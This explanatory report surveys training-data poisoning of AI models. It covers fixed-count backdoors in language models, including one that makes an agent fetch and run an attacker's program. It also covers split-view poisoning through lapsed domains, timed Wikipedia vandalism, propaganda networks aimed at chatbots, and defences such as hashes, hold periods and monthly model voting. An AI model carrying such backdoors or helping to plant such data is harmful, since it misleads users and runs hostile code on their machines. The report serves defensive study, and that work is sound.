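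Doubling the clean data works as well against a fixed-share attack as removing half of the planted documents, but only removal helps against a fixed-count attack. If an attacker plants 1,000 documents and the developer's filters catch three-quarters of them, the remaining 250 are enough for the gibberish backdoor. The filters would have to catch nine out of ten to leave only 100, the number at which the backdoor failed.

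### Why other studies report percentages

Earlier research measured tampering as a share of the data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, pretrained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters with 0.1 per cent of the tokens planted. They then fine-tuned the models and applied preference tuning, as a developer would to make a chatbot. They tried four attacks:

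- producing gibberish after a cue
- repeating the user's private prompt after a cue
- answering harmful requests after a cue
- preferring one product over another, or stating a false fact, with no cue at all

All but the third attack still had a measurable effect in the finished chatbots. The gibberish attack was the strongest, working on up to 100 per cent of prompts, so the team repeated it with less planted data. It still worked when planted data made up 0.001 per cent of the training data.

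Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so their experiment could not show whether an attacker needs a certain share of the dataset or a certain number of tokens. The effect was clear at 0.001 per cent of their dataset, or a million tokens, but no longer clear at the next level down, 100,000 tokens. Souly and colleagues found that 420,000 planted tokens were enough and about 168,000 were not. Both sets of results therefore fit a threshold of a few hundred thousand tokens for this kind of backdoor, although the planted documents differed and Zhang and colleagues tested their models after further training.

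A second well-known percentage comes from *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers put false medical information into the Pile, the collection of text sources that Longpre and colleagues used in their tests of variety. Replacing 0.001 per cent of the training tokens made models more likely to repeat medical errors. The tampered models did as well as clean ones on standard medical tests, so a hospital relying on those tests would not have detected the tampering.

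This attack has no secret cue. It aims to give wrong answers to anyone who asks about the subject, so the false pages have to compete with honest pages about the same thing. A simple count illustrates the difference. If k planted documents and h honest ones contain the same cue or discuss the same question, the planted share of the relevant evidence is

k / (k + h)

A made-up cue appears in no honest documents, so h is zero and tampered pages make up 100 per cent of the evidence however large the dataset is. For a question about a drug, h might be 750, so 250 false pages would make up 25 per cent of the evidence. If the dataset grew tenfold with the same mix of subjects, those 250 pages would make up only 3 per cent. Language models do not literally count documents, but the difference is a reason to think dilution might work against false claims on popular subjects and fail against backdoors.

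Rare subjects may also be easier to corrupt. When Alber and colleagues counted medical terms in the Pile, depression, strokes and blood pressure were among the most frequent, and the names of specific medicines were among the rarest. A few false pages about an obscure medicine would therefore compete with few accurate ones. The published percentages cannot confirm this, which would take an experiment in which researchers plant a constant number of false pages on common and rare subjects while the dataset grows.

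The influence of opinions planted without a cue does grow with the amount of planted text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports experiments with comments, like those in public discussions, that favoured one company or product over another. In a very small model, of 65 million parameters, the favoured name won 55.3 per cent of comparisons without tampering. This rose to 58.3 per cent when planted comments made up 0.001 per cent of the tokens, 64.8 per cent at 0.01 per cent, and 73.9 per cent at 0.1 per cent. The attack had no sharp threshold, so an attacker who plants less text gets less influence.

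### More complicated behaviour and larger models

The strongest evidence that tampering takes a fixed number of documents, whatever the size of the dataset, concerns attacks that make a model produce gibberish or switch languages. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the 250-document result does not prove that an attacker could plant a complicated behaviour, such as stealing data, in a frontier model.

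A newer experiment supports this caution. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a backdoor with more serious consequences, one that would make an agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. They pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, then trained them on clean data to work as agents that run commands on a user's computer. They counted a success if the agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts.

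With a rare cue and 2,500 planted documents, the 4-billion-parameter agent did so on 1.4 per cent of prompts. Those documents held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish. With 200 times as many documents, the figure was 20 per cent. The smaller attacks were each run only once and gave noisy results, with 50,000 documents producing a lower figure (0.8 per cent) than 2,500. Even so, the gap between 1.4 and 20 per cent suggests that this behaviour takes far more planted text than gibberish does. Because the dataset was always the same size, the experiment does not show whether a larger one would require more planted text.

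It is also unknown how these results carry over to the largest models. The fixed-count experiments covered a 43-fold range, from 6 billion tokens to 260 billion, and going from there to 15 trillion is a further 58-fold increase. Evidence on the effect of model size is mixed. When Hu and colleagues planted 0.1 per cent of the tokens and used a cue that occurs naturally in users' requests, the attack succeeded 13.1 per cent of the time at 600 million parameters, 51.9 per cent at 1.7 billion and 92.7 per cent at 4 billion. In the propaganda experiments, by contrast, larger models kept less of the planted preference after fine-tuning. The smallest model retained about 40 per cent of the effect, and those with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters retained less than 15 per cent. Zhang and colleagues saw a clear increase with model size only for the attack that makes the model repeat private prompts.

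All these researchers inserted the planted text themselves. An outsider would also have to get the pages into a crawl and past the developer's filters, and would probably have to plant more than 250 to be confident that enough got through.

### Whether later training removes the backdoor

Further training on clean data weakens some backdoors. When Souly and colleagues kept training the tampered Pythia models on ordinary text, the language-switching backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the planted examples. In the Llama experiments, fine-tuning on 100,000 clean examples after the planted ones reduced the backdoor's success rate to almost zero. The order matters, because the same amount of clean data had little effect when the planted examples were spread evenly through it.

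Training aimed at the planted behaviour worked much faster. Fine-tuning tampered versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo on a hundred German questions with English answers cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30 per cent. In Pythia, about 2,000 such examples brought it close to zero. But the researchers knew that the backdoor produced German, so they could choose examples that taught the opposite. They did not test whether their backdoors would survive the full training that a commercial chatbot receives.

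Ordinary safety training may do the same for behaviours it already targets. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the only attack that did not survive later training made the model answer harmful requests, which safety training teaches models to refuse. The attacks that made the model produce gibberish or repeat its prompts survived, perhaps because nothing in the later training discouraged those behaviours.

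The agent backdoor also survived three stages of training on clean data. In the 4-billion-parameter model with the naturally occurring cue, its success rate was 92.0 per cent after fine-tuning, 91.3 per cent after preference tuning and 92.7 per cent after a last stage that rewarded the agent for completing tasks correctly. The tampered models matched untampered ones on general tests and almost never issued the harmful command without the cue. A developer who ran only those tests would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor and could not have known which behaviour to train against.

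## Scraped web pages that change after they are checked

When an organisation checks a web page for tampering, the result applies only to the version it downloaded. The owner, or anyone who later gains control of the site, can still change the page. This is a problem when one organisation checks the data and another downloads it later, as happens with many large image datasets.

### Datasets that contain addresses

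A large image dataset is often published as a list of web addresses and captions, and anyone who wants to train on it must download the pictures from their original sites. LAION-5B, a public dataset released in 2022, has five billion entries, and its pictures would fill several hundred terabytes. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) give three reasons why maintainers publish addresses instead of copies: storage is expensive, the pictures may show private individuals, and other people own the copyright. Publishing addresses also means that if an owner deletes a photograph, later downloads of the dataset won't include it.

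The maintainer collects and checks a picture on one date, but a developer downloads whatever the same address returns months or years later. Carlini and colleagues call an attack that exploits this gap split-view poisoning. The attacker only has to control some of the addresses, and can do so without breaking into the maintainer's or the developer's systems. The cheapest legal way is to buy expired domain names.

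### Lapsed domains in ten datasets

To find out how many addresses were open to this attack, the team looked up every domain in ten datasets in May 2022 and again in August, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired if none of the four lookups found a record of it. They then calculated the share of pictures an attacker could have controlled by spending $1,000 on expired domains that were for sale.

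| Dataset | Released | Entries (millions) | Share on expired domains | Share for sale for $1,000 (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| Conceptual Captions | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
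| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% |

Older lists tend to have more expired domains, but new lists can have them too. The team checked COYO-700M on the day it was released, and the domains hosting 0.1 per cent of its pictures could already be bought within the $1,000 budget. Its maintainers had spent nearly a year collecting it, long enough for some of the first domains to lapse. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures.

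The attack affects only people who download the dataset after the attacker takes over the domains, so the team also measured how often people downloaded the datasets. They bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests. To exclude ordinary crawlers, they counted a download only if a single internet address requested at least 90 per cent of the dataset's pictures on those domains, and if those pictures made up at least half of its requests to the domains. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have tampered with. The domains returned an error message each time, so nobody received altered pictures.

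The attacker can change a picture but not its caption, which is fixed in the list. To test whether an attack could still work, Carlini and colleagues trained an image model on a private copy of LAION-400M. For each target, they replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025 per cent of the dataset, all from domains within a $1,000 budget. For six of ten targets, the model gave a chosen picture the wrong label the team had selected. With a second set of ten pictures, the team tried to make a safety filter treat harmless images as indecent, and succeeded about 90 per cent of the time. The success rates are rough because they come from a single training run, but the attacks needed far fewer pictures than $60 would buy.

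The team found no sign that anyone had carried out such an attack. They searched Conceptual Captions for domains that had both changed hands and begun to serve different pictures. The only one they found belonged to a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. In LAION-400M they examined a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most altered pictures, and none looked malicious. These results are from 2022 and 2023, and detecting any later attacks would require a new search.

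### Checking each picture against a hash

A cryptographic hash closes the gap if the maintainer computes it early enough. The check has four steps:

1. When the maintainer first collects a picture x, it computes the hash H(x) and publishes it beside the address and caption.
2. A developer later downloads a picture x′ from the same address.
3. The developer's software computes H(x′).
4. It keeps the picture if H(x′) = H(x) and discards it otherwise.

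An attacker who buys the domain can't get a different picture through this check, but the check only works if someone runs it. PubFig and FaceScrub already came with hashes, but the researchers found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset had code to verify them. After the team alerted maintainers, six datasets, including all four LAION collections in the table, added hashes of the image contents. The team also wrote a hash-checking option for img2dataset, the program behind about three-quarters of the requests to their domains.

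Rejecting every picture whose hash has changed leaves a much smaller dataset. Carlini and colleagues had kept the original pictures from a 2018 download of Conceptual Captions, and in 2023 they fetched the same addresses again. Of 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a developer who checked strictly would have trained on a third of the original dataset. The other 1.8 million still online had changed, mostly for innocent reasons. A site may compress its pictures again, crop them, or replace them with sharper versions, and any of these changes the hash completely.

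Strict checking also discards around fifty changed pictures for each one that a buyer of lapsed domains might have altered, because only about 34,000 of the 3.3 million pictures were on expired domains. A developer could instead discard only pictures from domains that have changed hands since the maintainer compiled the list. That would keep most of the dataset, but it would miss a site that an attacker had broken into without buying the domain. An apparent change of ownership can also be false. In Conceptual Captions, two domains that seemed to have new owners had merely lapsed and gone back to the old ones.

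Another option is a perceptual hash, which stays the same or nearly the same when a picture is only resized or compressed. COYO-700M came with hashes of this type. They help to tell a resized photograph from a missing one, but attackers can exploit this tolerance by designing a picture that produces an acceptable hash and still has the effect they want on training. Judging pictures by appearance may not save much of the dataset either. Carlini and colleagues compared pictures in LAION-400M by their visual content, with a strict threshold for similarity, and counted 183 million as modified within nine months of its release.

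Strict checking also gives up freshness, because a picture passes only if it hasn't changed since the list was made. This may be acceptable to a company that wants a stable set of labelled photographs, but a shop that trains on product pictures would lose the items whose pictures the suppliers had updated. Carlini and colleagues report that LAION-400M's maintainers made the use of hashes optional because many users put accuracy before security. Three large datasets that appeared after the paper's first release in 2023 had no hashes.

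### Copies of text

Developers of text datasets can avoid the problem more easily by distributing the text itself, because text takes up much less space than images. *K2-V2* (2025) describes an open language model whose main web training data comes from 99 stored snapshots of Common Crawl. After cleaning and deduplication, this data holds about 6.4 billion documents in 9.4 terabytes, which is more documents than LAION-5B has pictures, in a small fraction of the space. FineWeb also contains the text of its pages, so two developers who download the same release get the same words, and someone who later buys a domain can't alter them.

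Neither a copy nor a hash protects against text planted before the crawl. A copy may even preserve text that a site's moderators removed an hour later, and attackers can exploit this by timing Wikipedia edits to land just before a snapshot. The maintainer of an image list at least has an earlier version to compare against. An open crawl has no trusted original, and ordinary pages change so often and so much that a developer can learn very little from a difference between two visits.

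### Agreement across many sites

For open crawls, Carlini and colleagues suggest that developers could check whether sources agree, for example by trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. An attacker would then have to control many sites. They did not build or test such a system, and they note that any version would depend on how the developer uses the data.

Suppose a developer accepts a claim only if it appears on at least m unrelated sites, and an attacker pays c to control each site. The attack then costs m × c. At a hypothetical €10 per site, requiring 20 sites instead of one raises the cost from €10 to €200, which hardly matters to a government or a determined company. But the developer loses every true statement that appears on fewer than 20 sites. That would include much of the web's material on rare diseases, small towns and obscure software, where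 variety is most valuable.

Requiring agreement between sites also delays new information. A software company announces a change on its own site first, and other sites repeat it over the following days or weeks. Until enough of them have done so, the test can't distinguish the announcement from a planted page. The length of the delay depends on how popular the new fact is, and some facts never pass the test.

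The sites must also be independent, which is difficult to establish. Newspapers reprint agency reports, and spam sites copy each other automatically. In some languages, one institution publishes a large part of the online text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which presents a collection of 118 million state media articles, estimates that such articles make up as much as 17.8 per cent of the web data in Uyghur. Counting agreeing sites in such a language would confirm an official claim and reject a lone witness's denial. Most developers also delete duplicate text before training, so they would have to count agreeing sites first and decide whether twenty copies of one article are twenty sources or one.

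Checking whether sources agree seems better suited to a narrow job, such as verifying a medicine's dose in several reference works, than to screening a whole crawl. It also does little against a backdoor, because a page can contain a cue and a strange continuation without making any claim that could be checked against other sites.

### People who plant material for crawlers

Some people now openly publish bad training data as a protest or a deterrent. Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026, asks website owners to hide links that lead AI crawlers to faulty data. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reports that the data is code with logic errors and other bugs. The project's members say on its website that they want to damage machine intelligence, which they call a threat to the human species. An anonymous source told *The Register*,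 a technology news site, that the members work for major American AI companies, but nobody has confirmed this publicly. At launch, it was unclear how many websites would take part or how easily developers could filter out the data.

Poison Fountain aims to make models worse in general. Clean data dilutes that kind of damage, so the project would need a very large number of participating sites.

Visual artists object to image generators imitating their work. Nightshade, a tool from the University of Chicago, alters a picture in ways that people barely notice but that teach a model the wrong association if it trains on enough such pictures. A hash check would detect a treated picture that replaced an old one at the same address, but not a picture that was treated before it was first posted.

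Other site owners mainly want crawlers to leave them alone. A program named iocaine generates nonsense for crawlers to collect. Alden (2026), in *Poisoning scraperbots with iocaine*, explains that it is meant to make scraped text less useful and scraping uneconomic. A similar program, Nepenthes, traps crawlers in a maze of generated pages. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) scanned more than 443 million documents from two of the crawls in FineWeb, a real training dataset, and found one Nepenthes page. Common Crawl had archived 36 such pages in those two crawls. The researchers expected about one to survive, because a reconstruction of FineWeb's filters kept 3.0 per cent of archived Nepenthes pages. The surviving text was meaningless, yet the language filter classified it as English with 98.5 per cent confidence.

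One page among 443 million will not damage a model, but the finding is useful because it documents the whole route from a hostile website to a released dataset. *Anti-AI in the Wild* also reports that text from published poisoning attacks, which is more carefully written than maze pages, passed the filters about as often as clean text did.

### The Pravda network

The best-known campaign is the Pravda network, a group of websites that automatically republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. Pulse-Z cites a count by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, of up to 23,000 articles a day, compared with about 6,000 in 2024. Few people read the articles, and several research groups conclude that the sites exist largely to influence AI systems, which some of these groups call "LLM grooming".

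The sites could influence a chatbot through its training data or, for a shorter time, through the web searches it makes while answering. News reports often confuse the two. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) covered a widely cited report by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. The headline refers to training data, but the passage quoted from NewsGuard describes an attempt to infiltrate the "retrieved data" of chatbots, meaning what they find by searching.

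Most of the evidence about Pravda concerns search. NewsGuard found that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33 per cent of answers to relevant questions. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed study, criticises that report for using obscure questions, for not publishing all of them, and for counting some answers in which the chatbot had identified the claim as disinformation. The study put 13 questions to four chatbots in April 2025 and collected 416 answers. Only 5 per cent supported a false claim, and 8 per cent cited a Pravda site, often while warning that the claim was unverified. Nearly all the citations came in reply to very specific questions that closely matched Pravda stories and that reputable media had not covered.

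The paper concludes that gaps in reliable coverage explain these citations better than successful grooming does. The two explanations are compatible, though, because a campaign that publishes thousands of articles a day will fill many of those gaps, and the chatbot's user gets the same false answer in either case. Later tests of other material and other chatbots gave mixed results. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty* reports that the German broadcaster NDR asked chatbots 30 questions and got two answers that cited Pravda. The British think tank Demos tested five models on claims from a different Russian organisation, which is under EU and US sanctions. According to Jauns.lv's *Krievija mērķtiecīgi “indē” mākslīgo intelektu*, 16.6 per cent of the answers served the propaganda and 52 per cent rejected it.

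How quickly a false claim appears in a chatbot's answers can help show whether it came through training or search. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a writer who published an invented article on his own website, ranking himself first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots were repeating the claim less than 24 hours later. Although Schneier's title refers to training data, the claim almost certainly reached the chatbots through search, since developers do not normally collect a page, train on it and release the new model within a day.

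### Evidence from trained weights

Pravda pages have reached Common Crawl, a major source of training data. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council research group DFRLab, found 37 pages from the English-language site there in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. A monthly crawl has about two billion pages, so even if all 40,000 came from a single crawl, they would make up 0.002 per cent of it. Their share of the pages about Ukraine would be much higher, and that is the share that matters if the aim is to change a model's answers about the war.

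Nobody has yet shown that these pages changed a model's weights. DFRLab tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model that the public can download, by giving it the opening of an article and checking whether it could continue word for word without searching the web. The model's training data ended in December 2023, before most Pravda pages existed, so the test could not show whether Pravda pages change a model's weights.

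Meta's model did reproduce one older piece of propaganda almost word for word, a January 2023 article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year. The model could not reproduce anything from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages. Meta may have filtered them out, or the model may have trained on them without memorising the wording. Luck also kept some propaganda out of the archive. A Chinese network named Glassbridge built pages that load their text only when a browser runs a script. Common Crawl's program doesn't run scripts, so the pages DFRLab checked in the archive were empty.

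DFRLab argues that once a model has been trained on such text, the only remedy is to retrain it completely. The experiments with targeted fine-tuning suggest that complete retraining is not always necessary, but a developer is unlikely to know about every slanted article that needs correcting.

The strongest evidence that political text changes a model's weights comes from material written for ordinary readers. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues matched 3.1 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, a multilingual web dataset, to media that the Chinese state scripts or curates. These made up 1.64 per cent of the dataset's Chinese-language documents, but the share was as high as 24 per cent among those that mention political leaders or institutions. Given the first half of distinctive phrases from this material, commercial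 models completed 3 to 10 per cent of them, a rate at least as high as for phrases from general web text.

The team then gave an open model, Llama-2-13b, additional training on such documents. After training on 6,400 of them, nearly 80 per cent of its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's. This shows that the text can shift a model's answers, but not how far it has shifted those of commercial models, which train on far more data and go through later stages of training. The Chinese state may not have published any of the text with AI in mind, but for a company choosing its data, the intention makes little difference to the result.

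Developers can block known propaganda sites before training, but the sites' material also spreads to other pages. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Latvian company Tilde prepared data for a model in 34 European languages. Tilde first excluded domains on official and other blocklists, but still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text. So it sorted the Russian documents into 200 groups by topic and deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This removed about 5 per cent of the Russian documents, including any honest writing on those subjects that the groups contained.

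## Holding data back before training on it

Tilde's topic filter deleted some honest Russian text along with the propaganda. A developer who wants to keep such text can instead hold it back for a while, so that people have time to find tampering before training starts. The data is then less fresh, and the delay helps only if somebody checks the data in the meantime and the developer applies their corrections. Wikipedia is the best-studied case, because volunteers correct it constantly and anyone can see when they made each correction.

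### Bad edits that survive in a snapshot

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and editors usually undo vandalism within minutes. But developers often train on snapshots of the encyclopedia, which the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs the site, publishes at regular intervals. If the foundation copies an article before an editor undoes a bad edit, the edit stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues use the term "frontrunning" for deliberately timing an edit to be captured this way. The attacker needs only the ability to edit the page and a good estimate of when the foundation will copy it.

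A successful edit to Wikipedia can reach many models. Wikipedia supplied over 75 per cent of the words used to train BERT, an influential early language model from Google, and 1.5 per cent of the Pile, a public dataset for training language models.

To estimate the risk without vandalising anything, the researchers studied public records of edits from January 2021 to June 2022. They measured how accurately an outsider could have predicted when each English article would be copied, and how long bad edits lasted. About 32 per cent of the edits that editors undid had lasted more than an hour. From these measurements, they calculated that if an attacker had made one bad edit to every English article, about 6.5 per cent of the edits would have ended up in the snapshot.

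Nobody could make that many edits, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks the addresses of vandals. The calculation also assumes the best possible timing, chosen with hindsight. But it makes cautious assumptions about how well an attacker could predict the copying, and it allows only one attempt per article. At a success rate of 6.5 per cent, getting 250 tampered articles into one snapshot would take about 3,800 edits, which editors would probably notice. Someone who wanted to change only a few articles would need far fewer edits.

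The team repeated the analysis for 35 other languages and found a higher rate than in English for 22. The rates ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent, with a median of 8.2 per cent. A small encyclopedia takes less time to copy and changes less between snapshots, so an outsider can predict more accurately when its pages will be copied. Developers also tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia in languages with little other text. Google trained the multilingual version of BERT entirely on Wikipedia, in 104 languages.

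### Waiting for the moderators

Carlini and colleagues proposed two defences. In the simpler one, Wikimedia would copy the articles in random order over a full day. An attacker couldn't predict when Wikimedia would copy a given article, so they would have to keep the bad edit in place all day. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to find vandalism in English articles, so this would protect about 90 per cent of articles (1 − 2.5/24). The data would be almost as fresh, but the defence works less well against an attacker who uses new accounts to restore the edit each time someone removes it.

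The other defence is a hold period:

1. Wikimedia copies an article.
2. It keeps the copy back for longer than moderators normally need to find a bad edit.
3. It applies the corrections that trusted moderators made to the article during that time.
4. It releases the corrected copy.

The third step must exclude changes by everyone else. Otherwise an attacker could use the waiting time to remove honest text from the copy.

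In the English records, editors had undone 50 per cent of bad edits after five minutes and 90 per cent after a day. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would therefore cut the share that survives from 50 to 10 per cent, but the data would be about a day older. These percentages cover only the edits that somebody eventually undid, so they leave out vandalism that nobody has noticed. The method also tends to underestimate how long bad edits last, because it assumes that each correction was aimed at the edit immediately before it.

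A newer count suggests that some corrections take far longer. The Wikimedia engineer xcollazo (2026), in *spike_T426469_revert_window.md*, sorted about 467 million undone edits from all the foundation's wikis by how long each had stood. Editors had undone 55 per cent of them within 48 hours, 62 per cent within a week and 70 per cent within 30 days, but 13 per cent stood for more than a year. The engineer was trying to decide how far back a database should look for undone edits, and concluded on Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation's site for tracking technical work, that a 48-hour window would miss nearly half of them.

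But this count is a poor measure of tampering, because it includes honest edits that somebody disagreed with and edits by automated programs. On several small Wiktionaries (Wikimedia's dictionaries), editors or programs undid over 99 per cent of the affected edits in a later calendar month. That looks more like bulk maintenance than slow detection of vandals. The true figure for deliberate tampering could lie between the two sets of records or outside both. Still, a day's wait is probably less effective across all of Wikimedia's sites than it appears from the English figures.

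### What Wikimedia has changed

Carlini and colleagues told Wikimedia about the problem before publishing, and Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged it. The foundation has since rebuilt much of its snapshot system, apparently for other reasons. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026) records a decision in January 2026 to release files from a new export system and to stop publishing mid-month snapshots. The project's stated aims were to reduce maintenance and halve the time it takes to produce a monthly snapshot. A later task adds guaranteed service levels, and an early design goal was to publish the files with a delay of at most two days. None of these documents proposes delaying snapshots to give moderators time to make corrections.

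Publishing snapshots monthly gives attackers fewer chances to tamper, but it doesn't make any one snapshot safer, because each still contains whatever text was in place when the foundation copied it. It also means the latest snapshot is older on average. In 2022 the English snapshots began on the 1st and 20th of each month, so the latest one was on average about 8 days old, not counting the time needed to produce it. With one a month, the average is about 15 days.

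The new system writes its files from a stored table of edits, so the 2023 estimate may not apply to them. However, the engineers have no plans to move pages-articles, a widely used file containing the text of articles, off the old system. Nobody has published a new estimate for either system.

A developer can create a hold period without Wikimedia's help, because the foundation also publishes the full history of every page. To train on Wikipedia as it stood on 1 March, the developer waits for the 1 April history file and checks whether trusted editors have undone any of the 1 March text. If they have, the developer uses the last version before the bad edit. This takes a month and some computing, and it works equally well for languages with few moderators if the developer can wait longer.

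Wikimedia also supplies information that could help a developer decide which edits to hold. Its commercial service, Wikimedia Enterprise, provides "credibility signals", including machine-learning assessments of edits, records of which pages editors have protected, and flags for breaking news. Wikimedia Enterprise's *What are Credibility Signals* stresses that these signals don't filter edits or judge them good or bad, so the customer has to choose a cut-off. In early 2026 engineers added scores to the feed's entries from Wikidata, the foundation's database of facts, to show the risk that editors will undo an edit. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Integrate revertrisk to wikidata*, the feed sends an entry without a score if the scoring service fails, so a missing score doesn't mean that an edit is safe.

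Holding back official snapshots protects only the people who use them. Carlini and colleagues say Wikipedia forbids crawlers on its live site, but Wikimedia Foundation's *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* attributes 35 per cent of page views to bots crawling its sites. Not all of these bots collect training data, but those that do copy each page as it stands, including any vandalism that nobody has yet removed.

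### Calculating a hold period

A simple formula shows how an organisation could choose the length of a wait. It is an illustration with invented amounts, and no organisation is known to use it. Suppose that each day of delay costs s dollars in lost accuracy or sales. Let p be the probability that a batch of data contains tampering, and L the loss if the organisation trains on it, so that pL is the expected loss with no wait. If checkers find tampering at a constant rate, taking m days on average, the chance that they have still not found it after T days is e^(−T/m). The expected cost per batch is then

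C(T) = sT + pL × e^(−T/m)

An extra day of waiting always costs s. The reduction in expected loss is greatest at the start, at a rate of pL/m dollars a day, and shrinks as the wait goes on. The best moment to stop is when the two are equal:

s = (pL/m) × e^(−T/m)

Solving for T gives

T = m × ln(pL / (s × m))

If the result is negative, the organisation should not wait at all.

If a batch has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $2 million loss, pL is $20,000. If checkers need two days on average and each day of delay costs $2,000, the best wait is 2 × ln(5), or 3.2 days, which cuts the expected cost from $20,000 to about $10,400. If each day costs $12,000, the best wait is zero, because even the first day would reduce the expected loss by less than $10,000. An advertiser whose model gets measurably worse within hours could easily face delay costs this high.

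The formula assumes that checkers find nearly all tampering within a few multiples of m, but the times taken to undo edits on Wikimedia's sites have a much longer tail. The table compares the two, again with $2,000 a day and pL at $20,000. The last column applies the shares of edits still standing in xcollazo's count as if they were shares for tampering.

| Wait | Cost of delay | Total cost under the formula | Total cost with Wikimedia's detection times |
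|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| 2 days | $4,000 | $11,400 | $13,000 |
| 7 days | $14,000 | $14,600 | $21,700 |
| 30 days | $60,000 | $60,000 | $66,000 |

A two-day wait is worthwhile under both the formula and Wikimedia's detection times. A week-long wait is still better than not waiting under the formula, but with Wikimedia's detection times it is worse, because the last five days cost $10,000 and catch only another 7 per cent of the bad edits. An organisation that sets its hold period from an average detection time, rather than the whole distribution, could therefore wait too long.

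Some tampering will never be noticed however long the data waits. If u is the share that checkers can't detect, the cost becomes

C(T) = sT + pL × (u + (1 − u) × e^(−T/m))

and the best wait becomes

T = m × ln((1 − u) × pL / (s × m))

If half of all tampering is undetectable, the best wait in the $2,000 example falls from 3.2 days to 1.8, and waiting that long reduces the expected cost only from $20,000 to about $17,700. If 80 per cent is undetectable, the best wait is zero. The best wait gets shorter because each day of delay costs the same but there is less tampering to find. Carlini and colleagues raise the same difficulty with Wikipedia, where an attacker might make a series of small changes that look valid to human reviewers and affect only the model.

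Faster detection is worth more than a longer wait. In the $2,000 example, if all tampering is detectable and better tools cut the average detection time from two days to half a day, the best wait falls to 1.5 days and the expected cost to about $4,000. The organisation gets fresher data and a smaller expected loss, and could spend up to about $6,400 per batch on the improvement before the spending exceeded the savings.

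The hardest number to estimate is p. A company can estimate s by training on data of different ages and comparing the results, but it may have no record of successful tampering from which to estimate p. Attackers will also respond to the rule. If they know that a company holds data for three days, they can concentrate on tampering that usually goes unnoticed for longer, which raises m.

### Voting among models from different months

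An organisation can also admit new data at once but limit its influence. In *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, Wang and Feizi (2023) measure an attack by time, because an attacker can often add as many examples as he likes but can't add them to last year's data. An attack's earliness is how long before the end of data collection it began, and its duration is how long it lasted. If collection ends in December and an attacker planted examples from March to May, the attack has an earliness of ten months and a duration of three, counting the first and last months.

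Their defence trains a separate model on each month's data and lets the latest 24 models vote on each answer. An attack that began seven months ago can affect only the newest seven models. Suppose 20 models label a headline as politics and four label it as world news. Even if the attacker switched seven politics votes to world news, politics would still win by 13 to 11. The result holds however many examples the attacker planted, which is useful because a larger dataset does little to dilute a backdoor.

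Wang and Feizi tested this on 191,939 headlines that the news site HuffPost published in 71 months from 2012 to 2017. For each of the last 35 months, they sorted the headlines into 41 categories using models trained only on earlier data. With 24 single-month models, an attack provably could not change the vote for a sizeable share of headlines if it began no more than 8 to 11 months earlier, or if it lasted no more than 6 to 9 months. This follows from counting the votes, so they did not need to simulate an attack. The votes on the remaining headlines were closer, and a shorter attack might have changed them.

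The method also gives the operator a warning for each answer, because the margin of the vote shows how long an attack would have had to last to change that answer, even if the data already contains tampering. Defenders also have more time to find planted examples if an attacker has to keep adding them for most of a year.

The method needs only modest computing, because the organisation trains one new model a month and reuses the other 23. In the experiment, all the models shared one pretrained language model, which turned headlines into numbers, and only a small final layer differed from month to month. This saves work, but tampering with the shared model could affect every vote at once.

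The guarantee also requires reliable dates. HuffPost recorded when it published each headline, and a contributor couldn't change that date. The owner of a web page can put any date on it, so a developer who collects pages would have to use the date a crawler first fetched them. A purchased dataset may have no trustworthy dates.

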